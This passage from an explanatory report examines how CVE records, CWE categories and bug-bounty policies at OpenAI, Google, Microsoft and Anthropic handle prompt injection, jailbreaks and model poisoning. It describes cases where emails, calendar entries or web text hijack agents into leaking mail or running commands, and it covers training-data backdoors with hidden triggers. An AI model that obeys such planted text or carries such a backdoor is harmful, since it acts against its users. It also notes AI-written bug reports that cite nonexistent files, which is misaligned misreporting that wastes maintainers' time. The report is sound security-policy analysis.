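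According to a note on the entry, it should be used when the weakness is improper neutralisation while the program is generating the prompt. "Neutralisation" is the security term for making outside input harmless, as a parameterised query does for a database. Under the same note, the root cause might be a different weakness if the concern is a jailbreak, or a prompt that draws on third-party sources the program should not have trusted, as may happen in indirect prompt injection.

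The roofer's email from the first section falls into this gap. The problem is that a stranger's text could influence what the agent did at all, even though the agent's program may have correctly labelled the email as outside material. The note does not name the category to use instead, but CWE-441, the confused deputy category that David C of the NCSC linked to, seems a better fit.

CNAs often disregard the note. CIRCL listed 29 records under CWE-1427 by mid-November 2026. Two of them, published in October for the agents Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, have "indirect prompt injection" in their titles and CWE-1427 as their only category. Both agents could run commands with no allowlist and no human approval. These missing controls are arguably the root cause and certainly easier to correct than prompt injection. Another record, for REMS, describes users getting a chat assistant to reveal its hidden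 instructions, which is closer to a jailbreak. A fourth, for DeepSeek-Reasonix, follows the note's intent by adding CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

EchoLeak, the best-known case, is not on the list, because Microsoft filed it under CWE-74, a broader category that covers every kind of injection. A search of the catalogue's prompt injection category therefore misses some cases and returns others that arguably belong elsewhere.

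Classification is also inconsistent for ordinary software flaws. MITRE, the project's advisory and Snyk each put CVE-2026-25253, an ordinary coding error, in a different category. CWE-1427 has the distinct problem that its name suggests a remedy that may not exist. According to the entry, a model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious, and the model's training is a possible source of the weakness. The entry therefore covers both prompt-level and model-level weaknesses, but its title describes only an error in the surrounding program.

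### Fixes around the model

All three OpenClaw fixes changed the program around the model. One added a confirmation step, another required a secret, and the third narrowed a default setting. GitLab also released its fix as a new version of its program. How Microsoft fixed EchoLeak is less certain because its record does not describe the change. According to Willison's analysis, closing the route by which data left the system would have been enough. None of the five records mentions retraining or replacing a model.

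Fixing a flaw in code leaves evidence that retraining a model would not. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* excludes 130 of OpenClaw's 602 advisories because the code change that fixed the flaw could not be recovered. For the other 472, anyone can look up what the developers changed.

Calling a prompt injection flaw "fixed" means only that the reported attack should no longer work. A GitLab administrator who installs version 17.8.2 can expect that attackers will no longer reach private issues by the reported route, but cannot conclude that the model now ignores planted instructions. Someone may find another route, which would get its own CVE number.

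The CVE system also partly explains this pattern. A CVE record needs an affected product, and suppliers usually identify theirs by program version, so flaws that can be fixed in the program are the easiest to record. For example, the description for CVE-2025-36730, a prompt injection flaw in the coding tool Windsurf, names the model the tool was using, SWE-1, but the field for affected versions lists only the tool's version, 1.10.7. Someone running that version with a different model cannot tell from the record whether the flaw affects them. People within the CVE Program disagree about whether a model should be able to have its own CVE number.

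### Copies in national databases

Several national CERTs republish CVE records in their own databases. These copies contain little new information and are different from the warnings about OpenClaw that Belgium and others wrote for their readers.

*CVE-2026-25474* (2026), from Croatia's national CERT (CERT.hr), gives the official English description under Croatian headings, with the correct score of 7.5. CERT.hr's page on the session flaw, *CVE-2026-27004* (2026), shows a score of 0.0 instead of the official 6.9, probably because GitHub scored this flaw only under CVSS version 4, which the page does not seem to support. A visitor could easily take the zero to mean that the flaw is harmless.

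The Dutch version, NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-28454* (2026), is more elaborate. It is a machine-readable file on the second webhook record and includes the Dutch centre's own severity score. It went through 22 revisions between 5 and 20 March, one of them summarised only as "Unknown change". The file seems to merge several sources without reconciling them, since its product list has version ranges ending at 2026.2.1, 2026.2.2 and 2026.2.14. The centre warns that it gathers the information from open sources, cannot guarantee its accuracy, and intends it for professionals.

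Spain's INCIBE also publishes copies of CVE records. Its *CVE-2026-25253* matches the official score and version. Its *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), last modified in August 2025, classifies EchoLeak as command injection, a narrower category than the one in Microsoft's current record.

Copies of CVE records in national databases are convenient for a company whose security software reads a national feed. Finding the same flaw in four of these databases is not independent confirmation, because all four entries copy one record. When a copy differs from the original, the cause is more likely to be a conversion error or an old version than a considered disagreement. The copies help a home user in Zagreb very little, because the important text is still in technical English.

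### Whether attackers have used these flaws

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used. As of autumn 2026, it included neither EchoLeak nor any OpenClaw flaw. Those are the most prominent cases, but it could include a flaw in a lesser-known agent.

CISA also adds a brief assessment to many CVE records. For CVE-2026-25253 it noted that a public demonstration of the attack existed, and for the other four flaws in the table it recorded no exploitation. These assessments can become outdated. The one for CVE-2026-25253 dates from 3 February, two days after the record appeared, and attackers may have begun to exploit the flaw since. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) includes an estimate from EPSS, a statistical model that predicts how likely attackers are to try a given flaw within the next 30 days. On 11 October the estimate was 24%, higher than for about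 98% of the flaws EPSS covers. Although this is not evidence of an attack, it suggests that people who still run a January version of OpenClaw should not rely on the catalogue for reassurance.

The catalogue's entry requirements also make it a poor measure of attacks on agents. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and there is a clear remedy such as an update. A prompt-level weakness that no CNA has numbered cannot qualify, however often attackers use it. Customers usually have no remedy to apply for a flaw in a hosted service like Copilot. Evidence of exploitation is also hard to find because a hijacked agent acts with its owner's credentials, so the mail provider's logs would show the owner's agent sending the owner's mail. A company might investigate that, but a home user would probably never find out about the attack.

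## The CVE Program's search for a rule on AI flaws

When Microsoft and GitLab gave CVE numbers to prompt injection flaws, each company interpreted the CVE Program's general rules for itself. The program has been working on specific guidance for AI since 2024 but does not appear to have published any. By 2026 it had largely turned to a different problem, the huge number of ordinary bugs that AI systems now find.

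### Who runs and pays for the program

MITRE runs the CVE Program, and CISA is its sole sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The program's board votes on its rules and working groups. The board's membership list for 19 August (CVE Board, 2026) includes people from Microsoft, Red Hat, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Panasonic, CISA, NIST and MITRE, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who then led vulnerability response at CISA, told a conference in April that AI companies "should be better represented" in the program.

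The CVE Program's US government funding was in doubt in 2025 until a last-minute reprieve (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). That June, members of the CVE Board (2025) were still worried about money. They discussed seeking funds from other governments and how to keep the program neutral if they did. CISA argues that it should keep leading the program because private owners would have conflicts of interest.

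In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026) heard that the program faced no sudden loss of funding in March. One member again asked to see MITRE's contract with CISA, and the secretariat again said it could not share it. Outside members therefore vote on the program's rules without seeing the contract that funds it. Cerkovnik said in April that funding had "never been an issue", which is hard to reconcile with the events of 2025 unless she meant that the problem was the contract rather than the budget.

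DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) described a proposed addition to the 2027 defence bill that would write CISA's role in the CVE Program into law. By August, officials were warning against rules that could stop the program from adapting, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). Their warning is reasonable for AI, since the program has not yet decided what its own rules should be. Cerkovnik will have left CISA before the outcome is known. She planned to start a new job in November, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (2026).

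### The AI working group and its playbook

The CVE Program's AI working group grew out of a few extra meetings about AI that became regular. In August 2024, members of the CVE Board asked whether they should have voted on the group first, and they agreed that somebody should draft a charter (CVE Board, 2024).

By early January 2025 the group was writing a document on when AI-related vulnerabilities should get CVE IDs. The CVE Board (2025) planned to use it to guide CNAs once there was a consensus, and wanted blog posts in the meantime so the final guidance would not surprise people.

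The group surveyed its members on how CVE assignment should work and in which specific cases they would assign a number. The CVE Board (2025) minutes for 22 January report "surprisingly mixed results" and continuing difficulty in defining an AI-related vulnerability. They include no figures or cases, so it is unclear whether members disagreed about jailbreaks, poisoned data or something else. The wording should not be given much weight, because Microsoft's Teams Copilot drafted the minutes before people reviewed them.

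Some of the disagreement may have been about the meaning of terms such as "model", "system", "architecture" and "parameters", which the group was also trying to define. Someone who counts the filters around a model as part of it will find many more model vulnerabilities than someone who counts only the weights, the numbers that training produces.

By June 2025 the group had collected a sample of existing AI-related CVEs to discuss with the groups that work on CWE categories and CVSS scores. It was also developing a "playbook" for sorting reports and assigning numbers, with a first draft due in July. On 1 October the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft written for organisations that release products containing AI. The draft covered prompt injection and "model deserialization bugs", in which loading a model file can run code hidden inside it. The group stressed that most issues arise in the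 applications that use models rather than in the models themselves.

The group wanted the board's feedback on whether the draft was clear and relevant, particularly its criteria for assigning CVE IDs. Attendees also discussed the need for precise guidance on telling a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit, and whether a white paper or a blog post would be the better format.

There is no sign that the program ever published the playbook. It is not on the CVE Board (2026) agenda for 5 August or the agendas for the next two meetings. The October 2025 minutes are therefore the best public evidence of its contents. They omit the most contentious part, which is how a CNA should handle issues that do not arise in applications, even if those are a minority. Each CNA still has to interpret the general rules for itself, and OpenAI has written its own assignment rules.

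### NVIDIA's argument against numbering models

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, takes the working group's point further. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and to frameworks, the software that loads and runs a model. It sorts most of the CVEs that people propose for models into three categories:

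- Flaws in the application or framework around the model, such as insecure handling of user sessions. These deserve a CVE, but for the software and not for the model.
- Supply chain problems, such as tampered weights, poisoned datasets or a compromised download site. NVIDIA would handle these mainly by checking where files and data come from.
- Statistical behaviours of models, such as memorising training data or responding badly to hostile input. NVIDIA does not consider these vulnerabilities at all and expects application developers to design around them.

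For anything that remains, NVIDIA suggests asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE ID would help users identify and correct it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. For example, any model that answers unlimited questions may leak something about its training data, so a CVE record for one model would describe a risk common to all such models.

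NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, where an attacker can extract data from a database that is working as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed on the attacker's query. David C of the NCSC pointed out that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which weakens the comparison. NVIDIA's rule would make the agent's developer responsible for a weakness they can contain but not remove.

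The exception is deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious samples in the training data so that a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour. This produces a specific set of weights that misbehaves in a repeatable way, which people can track like a faulty program. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may warrant a CVE, but believes that checking where data and files came from is often the better remedy.

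The argument is strongest as practical advice, because readers of a CVE record want to know what to do next, and they can't learn that from "this model can be jailbroken." The argument also fits most of the evidence so far, since all the OpenClaw fixes described earlier changed the program around the model.

### Whether a violated security property is enough

The opposing view is that a weakness counts as a vulnerability if it lets somebody violate a security property, wherever the weakness is located. This view is closer to the text of the CVE rules, which define a vulnerability by its security impact and the policy it breaches, regardless of the type of technology.

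NVIDIA cites much the same definition but adds that the model must have failed at its intended function. It therefore regards a model that reveals a private record from its training data as behaving as expected, because the model's function is to produce likely text. But a web page with a missing login check also runs exactly as its code specifies. The missing check is a vulnerability because it lets strangers read data they should not see, and the model's leak seems to be one for the same reason.

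Under this view, not every bad answer would get a CVE number. A rude poem, for example, does not violate anyone's confidentiality. Jailbreaks remain debatable, because focusing on the security property does not settle whether a developer's content rules are a security policy.

NVIDIA's other test, whether a CVE ID would help users of that particular model, is sensible but also isn't part of the CVE definition. The program already accepts records that give customers nothing to do, such as the one for EchoLeak. *No CVE No Problem*, from the security company Zafran, also argues for shared identifiers, because defenders find it harder to write detection rules and set repair deadlines if every researcher describes the same method of data poisoning differently. This supports the need for common names more than it supports using CVE IDs as those names.

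Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* places even model poisoning, NVIDIA's one exception, outside the scope of the CVE system. The company wants to connect existing ways of sharing vulnerability information with newer efforts to catalogue AI risks. It supports the White House's plan for a centre where organisations would share information about threats to AI.

The two sides would probably agree on most real cases. Both would assign a CVE number to a flaw in the code that loads a model, but not to a rude poem the model wrote. They would disagree about a model that follows planted instructions far more often than its competitors or its own next version. NVIDIA is right that the agent's developer should limit the damage in code. But the weakness is specific to one model, at least in degree, and a developer choosing between two versions would want to know about it. A CVE record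 may be a poor way to tell them, because CVE records describe flaws that are either present or absent, and a higher failure rate is a measurement.

### Five assumptions of a CVE record

A useful CVE record normally depends on a named product, a list of affected versions, a failure that others can reproduce, a responsible supplier and a fix. The CVE rules do not require a fix, but most people who look up a record hope to find one.

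Two hypothetical cases show how well these assumptions fit AI models. In the first, someone jailbreaks a model that runs on its developer's servers and is used in a chat service and several companies' agents. In the second, an attacker poisons the training data of a free mail-sorting model that people download and run themselves, so that a hidden trigger changes how it sorts.

| Assumption | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Poisoned model for download |
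|---|---|---|
| Named product | Partly met | Met |
| Affected versions | Poorly met | Met for the original file |
| Reproducible failure | Partly met | Met if the trigger is known |
| Responsible supplier | Met, unless other models are affected | Depends on who published it |
| Fix | Poorly met | Met for users |

The model can be named as the product affected by the jailbreak, but its name does not identify everything affected, because the same model may refuse the request in an agent with strict filters and comply in one without them. Identifying the affected version is harder. The developer can change the model or its filters overnight without announcing a new version, and customers have no copy to check. A tester can reproduce the failure only some of the time, say in six attempts out of twenty, and that rate may change the next day. The developer is clearly the supplier to contact, unless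 the jailbreak also works on competitors' models.

The lack of a lasting fix also affects disclosure. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, recorded a discussion of whether coordinated disclosure is feasible when a flaw may be "unpatchable". If no patch is coming, there is no obvious date for making the flaw public. Several participants also worried that AI vulnerabilities attract unusual attention, which gives companies a reason not to disclose them or even look for them.

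The poisoned model fits much better, which supports NVIDIA's decision to make it the exception. The file has a name and a digital fingerprint that shows whether two copies are identical. A tester who knows the trigger can demonstrate the problem, and users can delete the file and install a clean model. This works because a poisoned model closely resembles tampered software. Copies that other people have trained further and republished under new names fit less well, because their fingerprints differ and nobody may know which still respond to the trigger.

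This assumes there is a supplier to coordinate with. An honest developer who published a model after an outsider had poisoned the data can handle the report like any other, but if the attacker published the model, there is no one to coordinate with. As with malicious skills, the CVE rules could treat two files with the same hidden behaviour differently depending on whether the author or an intruder put it there, though users would need a warning about both.

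### The share of CVE records that involve AI

The CVE list itself gives some idea of how often these cases arise. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, analysed about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 with a system of several AI agents. It used an "actor-critic" design, in which one part proposes an answer and another checks it. The system put each record into one of three categories:

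- Non-AI.
- AI supply chain, for traditional vulnerabilities in the software that AI products depend on.
- Adversarial AI, for threats aimed at the AI itself. The system then matched these records to NIST's 2025 list of such attacks.

About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Supply chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records (about 1,340) and adversarial flaws 0.52% (about 670). Adversarial records became more common from 2024. Some of the attack types NIST lists were underrepresented, and Maugeri called for more research on them and for more detailed CVE write-ups.

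The two-to-one ratio is consistent with the working group's view that most issues lie outside the model, but it does not strongly support that view because the study could count only flaws with CVE numbers. If CNAs doubt that a model's behaviour qualifies for a number, they will publish few records about it, however common the problem is.

The categories are also so small that rare labelling mistakes could distort them. If the system had wrongly labelled one in every 200 ordinary records as adversarial, it would have produced about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the whole category. The study predates OpenClaw, whose flaws have since added hundreds of records. Most of those describe ordinary coding errors, so the share of records related to AI has probably risen while the number that concern models has barely changed.

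### Flaws found by AI and flaws in AI

In 2026 the CVE Program discussed AI constantly, but usually as a tool for finding bugs. The flaws AI finds may have nothing to do with AI products. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a limited group in April, found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. The CVE system can record conventional flaws like these without any new concepts. A person can also find a flaw in AI by hand, for example by noticing that an agent obeys a sentence in an email.

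The two problems can overlap. The first OpenClaw flaw to receive a CVE number, for example, was a conventional coding error in an AI agent, and two security companies found it with automated tools. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. More staff and better software can clear a backlog of conventional bugs, but they cannot settle whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

The backlog came first because the number of CVEs was growing. The program published 48,171 in 2025. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, reported that it had published more than 67,000 in 2026 by 18 September, and that a forecasting site projected 96,000 by the end of December. That forecast was too low, as Clubic reported in November that the year's total had passed 100,000. Serious flaws also increased. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300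 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos.

### The forum of 30 July

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the online forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery that the program held on 30 July. According to the notes published by the CVE Program (2026), some participants reported receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. They also complained of duplicates, false positives and burnout. Badly written AI reports had become less common, but the polished ones that replaced them could be just as wrong and took longer to reject.

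Volunteers who maintain open-source software seem to be the worst affected. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described reports that cite nonexistent files and functions. Ken Williams of Broadcom said that companies may find a flaw themselves, then have outsiders report it months later. AI also saved people time, notably in drafting CVE records and reproducing reported problems, but for most teams this did not make up for the extra reports.

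In a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued that CVE is a system for naming vulnerabilities and that a longer list of names partly reflects better reporting. Only a small fraction of CVEs require urgent action. This is a fair answer to panic about the growing number of CVEs, but maintainers still have to read every report to find the urgent ones.

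Flaws in AI systems were a minor theme. A few survey respondents mentioned prompt attacks, data leaks, immature AI libraries and the difficulty of managing agents' identities and access rights. The published takeaways do not mention whether a model's behaviour can be a vulnerability.

The flood of AI-generated reports still affects people who report flaws in agents. A small project that makes an agent or a skill may receive dozens of them alongside one careful report about prompt injection. The careful report may look weaker because the failure it describes does not occur on every run.

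### The pilot for frontier AI companies

The program also wanted the companies that develop the most capable models to take on some of the work those models create. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets these companies become CNAs for vulnerabilities they discover. The pilot runs for six months, after which the program will review it and may extend, change or end it.

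Participants must do more than the ordinary rules require. They must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, assign a CWE category and give the most usable information they can about affected versions. Where feasible, they must also propose a fix or other remedy, unless the maintainer has said such proposals are unwelcome. They must not assign a CVE ID to a flaw that matters only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation.

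Before assigning a number, a participating AI company must check who else might have the right to assign it. If the supplier is a CNA, the company must leave the numbering to the supplier. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company must first try to work with that one. The company must tell suppliers that are not CNAs that they can choose any CNA to assign the number. If no CNA has assigned one after 72 hours, the AI company can assign the number and publish the record itself.

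Under the 72-hour rule, a hobbyist who writes OpenClaw skills could return from a long weekend to find a public record of a flaw they have not fixed. The pilot makes this less likely by requiring participants to notify suppliers before disclosing anything and to minimise avoidable exposure of unfixed flaws. The rule also permits publication without requiring it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a longer normal period of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, although both were 90 days until November. The program probably meant the 72 hours to settle only who issues the CVE number, but the text also covers when the details can be published.

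On 5 August the CVE Board described the pilot as a limited way to bring in organisations that might submit reports on a large scale, and said it did not change the rules for existing CNAs. Two weeks later members discussed scope, duplicate findings and who gets credit, and asked a small group to suggest any adjustments.

The pilot offers little help with flaws in AI. Its requirements closely match the five assumptions of a CVE record, so they suit a bug in a web server but would be hard to meet for a jailbreak. It gives no guidance on whether an AI company that found a weakness in a competitor's model could assign it a CVE number. One sentence in the document could be read as directing the research at frontier labs' own products, but nearly everything else concerns reports to other suppliers.

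### More records and less analysis

The increase in volume has also led the program to tighten a rule that matters for agents, which is that each CVE ID should cover only one vulnerability. One CNA had started to group several under a single ID, citing the number of findings and the time it saved. On 2 September the CVE Board (2026) planned to change the rule from a recommendation to a requirement, with penalties for CNAs that ignore it.

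The stricter rule is helpful for conventional software, because security tools track flaws by CVE number. It would also discourage records like the one for OpenClaw's session tools, which included a separate problem with webhook secrets. It is less clear how to count prompt injection flaws, and the stricter rule makes the count more important without making it easier to decide. If an agent obeys planted text in emails, calendar invitations and web pages, a CNA could count three vulnerabilities, because developers can close each route separately, or one, because the model's tendency is the same in all three.

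On 22 September, CISA published a plan for better CVE data that covers the program's governance, participation, data systems and record content. According to Mascellino, the plan lists possible metrics, such as how often records need correcting, but sets no targets or deadlines. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reported that experts were sceptical, partly because the plan did not deal with software identifiers, the standard names that let a computer match a record to an installed product. That gap is likely to be a bigger problem for AI models, which developers often copy, modify and rename.

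In April, NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database. Submissions in the first quarter were a third higher than a year earlier. Edwards (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization* that NIST asked the public in August how to modernise the database. One reply, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, proposed four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system.

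When NIST analyzes less, people outside the CNA have fewer chances to notice a questionable entry. CNAs already file similar prompt injection flaws under different CWE categories, and flaws in consumer agents will often fall outside NIST's priorities. Anyone who later tries to count such flaws, as Maugeri did, will depend even more on how each CNA described them.

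## OpenAI's CVE policy and what other AI companies accept

Under the CVE Program's general rules, a company that is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) usually decides first whether a flaw in its own product gets a CVE number. Even participants in the program's pilot for frontier AI companies may not assign numbers to flaws in another CNA's products. Letting the supplier decide first makes some sense because it has the code and logs and can best tell whether a report describes a new problem, but it also benefits from a short public list of flaws.

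OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products and services, so anyone who wants a CVE ID for a flaw in one of its agents must first try to convince OpenAI to assign one.

### The clauses of OpenAI's policy

OpenAI (2025) published its CVE assignment policy on 20 November 2025. The policy covers technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, data or distributed software, but several clauses narrow that scope.

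OpenAI assigns CVE numbers only to flaws that outsiders report. If its own staff find a serious bug in an app that people have already installed, the policy does not provide for a number, even though those people need the update just as much. This gap will probably grow as AI companies use their models to search their own code for bugs.

The policy also excludes model behaviour and content, such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses". OpenAI asks people to report these through other channels. The exclusion probably doesn't break the CVE rule against refusing a number solely because a product uses AI, since it covers a kind of problem rather than a kind of product.

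OpenAI's CVE policy does not mention prompt injection. An email that makes an agent forward private messages compromises confidentiality, which is in scope, but through the model's behaviour, which is not. The policy seems to cover such a flaw, because none of OpenAI's examples of excluded model behaviour involves an outsider attacking a user. However, the wording leaves OpenAI free to decide otherwise.

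For flaws within this scope, OpenAI will "generally" assign a CVE ID if the flaw is in software it distributes, and will "generally" not reserve one for server-side issues. It gives no criteria for exceptions.

Finally, OpenAI requires a flaw to be exploitable and "important". It does not assign CVE numbers to misconfigurations, informational findings or defence-in-depth fixes, which add a further layer of protection. The CVE definition requires a security impact but sets no threshold of importance. The term "misconfiguration" is ambiguous. Excluding a customer's own bad settings is uncontroversial, but excluding unsafe settings that OpenAI ships would conflict with the CVE rule that insecure defaults should count as vulnerabilities.

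OpenAI handles accepted reports through ordinary coordinated disclosure, though its policy sets no deadline for a fix. It aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and often reserves a CVE number once it has confirmed the flaw and started on a fix. It credits finders who want to be named and lists its public CVEs on a disclosure page.

### Three invented reports

Suppose somebody finds that OpenAI's desktop app saves a login token in a file that other people with accounts on the same computer can read. OpenAI distributes the app and users have to update it, so the flaw would get a CVE number if OpenAI considered it important enough. The public would then learn the affected versions, the type of flaw, how to fix it and perhaps who found it.

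A second finder shows that a planted email can make an agent on OpenAI's servers send a user's other messages to a stranger. OpenAI fixes this on its servers by preventing the agent from sending mail while it reads a stranger's message. Nobody has to install anything, so the flaw would probably not get a CVE number. Unless OpenAI or the finder published an account, users would not hear of the flaw or learn whether anyone had exploited it before the fix.

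The finder might still earn a reward. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that pose a real risk of abuse even if they are not security vulnerabilities. It covers text from a third party that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time, which makes reports easier to check but excludes attacks that can still be dangerous. If a planted email worked one time in five, and each attempt was independent, an attacker who sent ten would have an 89% chance of at least one success.

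In the third report, a user gets the model to write something OpenAI forbids. This jailbreak would not get a CVE number and would normally not qualify for the safety bounty either, but OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for particular harms, such as biological risks, that researchers can apply to join. The public would learn about the jailbreak only if the finder or OpenAI described it.

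The planted email is arguably the worst of the three, since a stranger could use it from anywhere, while the desktop bug requires an account on the same computer. Yet only the desktop bug would reliably get a public record, because OpenAI's policy for security flaws gives more weight to where the software runs than to the harm.

### Why server-side fixes go unnumbered, and the cost

OpenAI does not explain this rule in its policy, but there is a reasonable case for it. Customers of a hosted service have no version to check and nothing to install. Security teams already have a very large number of new CVE records to deal with, and records that require no action from them would add to that work.

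Flaws are harder to count or compare when companies differ in which ones they number. Microsoft gave a CVE number to EchoLeak, a flaw in a hosted service, and has since numbered another Copilot flaw. The second was a chain of three vulnerabilities that the security firm Varonis found, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft recorded the whole chain as CVE-2026-24301, with a score of 8.8. Someone comparing assistants by searching the CVE list could easily conclude that Microsoft's had more trouble with such attacks than OpenAI's. The difference might lie entirely in what each company numbers, in which case the comparison would penalise Microsoft for being more open.

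Without a CVE record like EchoLeak's, users also lack a shared name for a flaw when they ask whether it exposed their data. A public list of server-side fixes could serve the same purpose without CVE numbers if it gave the dates, the data at risk and any evidence of misuse. OpenAI's disclosure page does not serve that purpose because it covers only public CVEs.

The case for not disclosing a flaw is much weaker when customers choose which version of the software to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes flaws that a researcher named Guan found in agents that connect to GitHub. Anthropic rated its flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed the finding about its Copilot agent as a known issue it could not reproduce, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed sum for the flaw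 in its Gemini agent. None of the companies issued a CVE number or an advisory, although some users had pinned their setups to older versions and might never learn that these were vulnerable. Anthropic added to the security notes in its documentation, but existing users rarely reread documentation.

### What Google, Microsoft and Anthropic accept

Google used to handle AI problems under a programme for abuse of its products. In October 2025 it moved them to a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program, announced in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). Complaints about what a model says go through the product's feedback button instead. Google says this is because the button records the model version and the user's context, which its safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is sensible, since retraining depends on many examples and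 a bug report supplies only one.

Judging by press accounts, Google's exclusion of prompt injection from its AI bug bounty programme seems to apply to people who manipulate their own session. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injection among the exclusions, along with jailbreaks. But heise online's *Google* reports that Google accepts prompt injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions two qualifying examples. In one, planted text unlocks a door through Google Home, and in the other it sends the attacker a summary of someone's mail. According to SecurityWeek, the top standard reward is $20,000, for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as the Gemini app.

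Microsoft also judges prompt injection by its effect. Its severity classification for AI systems rates an injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to important. Microsoft does not count getting an assistant to reveal its hidden standing instructions as a vulnerability. It assesses harmful content separately, as either in or out of scope, and gives it no severity rating.

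Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, a top-quality report of a critical flaw in "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, earns $8,000, compared with $20,000 for an equally good report of a critical SQL injection. A prompt injection that exposes private data might earn $12,000 as information disclosure, since Microsoft pays the highest award for which a report qualifies. Injections that affect only the attacker earn nothing. People can report harmful content by selecting "AI derived harm" on the form, but these reports normally earn no bounty.

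Microsoft also tells people who find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to report them directly to OpenAI. Someone who notices a weakness in one of those models while using Copilot would therefore have to report it to OpenAI, whose CVE policy excludes model behaviour.

Anthropic's bounty policy of 7 May 2026 covers code and infrastructure. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which people can report to a separate email address. The policy does not mention prompt injection, but Anthropic accepts some reports of it. In August, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reported that Anthropic had patched a prompt injection flaw in Claude Code, its programming agent, and assigned it CVE-2026-54316. The flaw let attackers run code and steal credentials.

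Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks too, but only to test a particular defence. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it offered invited testers up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many topics on an unreleased system. By comparison, OpenAI pays at most $7,500 for a safety report, according to SecurityWeek.

| Company | Planted text that harms another user | Jailbreaks and harmful content |
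|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $7,500 under the safety bounty, if it works at least half the time | Normally out of scope; occasional private programmes |
| Google | Accepted if it changes an account or leaks data; standard maximum $20,000 | Feedback button in the product |
| Microsoft (consumer Copilot) | Up to $8,000, or $12,000 if it counts as information disclosure | "AI derived harm" on the report form; normally no bounty |
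| Anthropic | Not named in the policy, but accepted in some cases | Separate email address; special programmes for testing defences |

All four companies roughly distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaks, though they use different terms. This is reasonable for a security team, but it means that someone who finds that a model is unusually easy to mislead rarely earns a bounty without also showing a way to harm somebody.

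Microsoft and Anthropic also limit reports about problems they already know about. Microsoft may refuse a bounty for any type of flaw if it is investigating a broad fix. Anthropic is working on a general fix for ways to get around Claude Code's permission prompts, and warns that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix will cover them. Neither company could sensibly pay for every variation on one weakness, but users have no public record of the weakness while the work continues, and people who expect no payment have less reason to report a variation that the general fix might miss.

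### Two reports that companies declined

In February 2026 the security company LayerX disclosed a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's desktop assistant to other programs and services. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* describes an attack that starts when a stranger puts instructions in a calendar entry. If the user has one extension for the calendar and another for running commands, and makes a vague request to deal with upcoming events, the assistant carries out the stranger's instructions on the user's computer. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users, and rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity.

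Anthropic decided not to fix the flaw, saying that it "falls outside our current threat model". It argued that users choose which extensions to install and what to permit, and that the extensions run with those permissions. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has allowed the tools to run without asking first, and recommended the same caution as with any third-party software.

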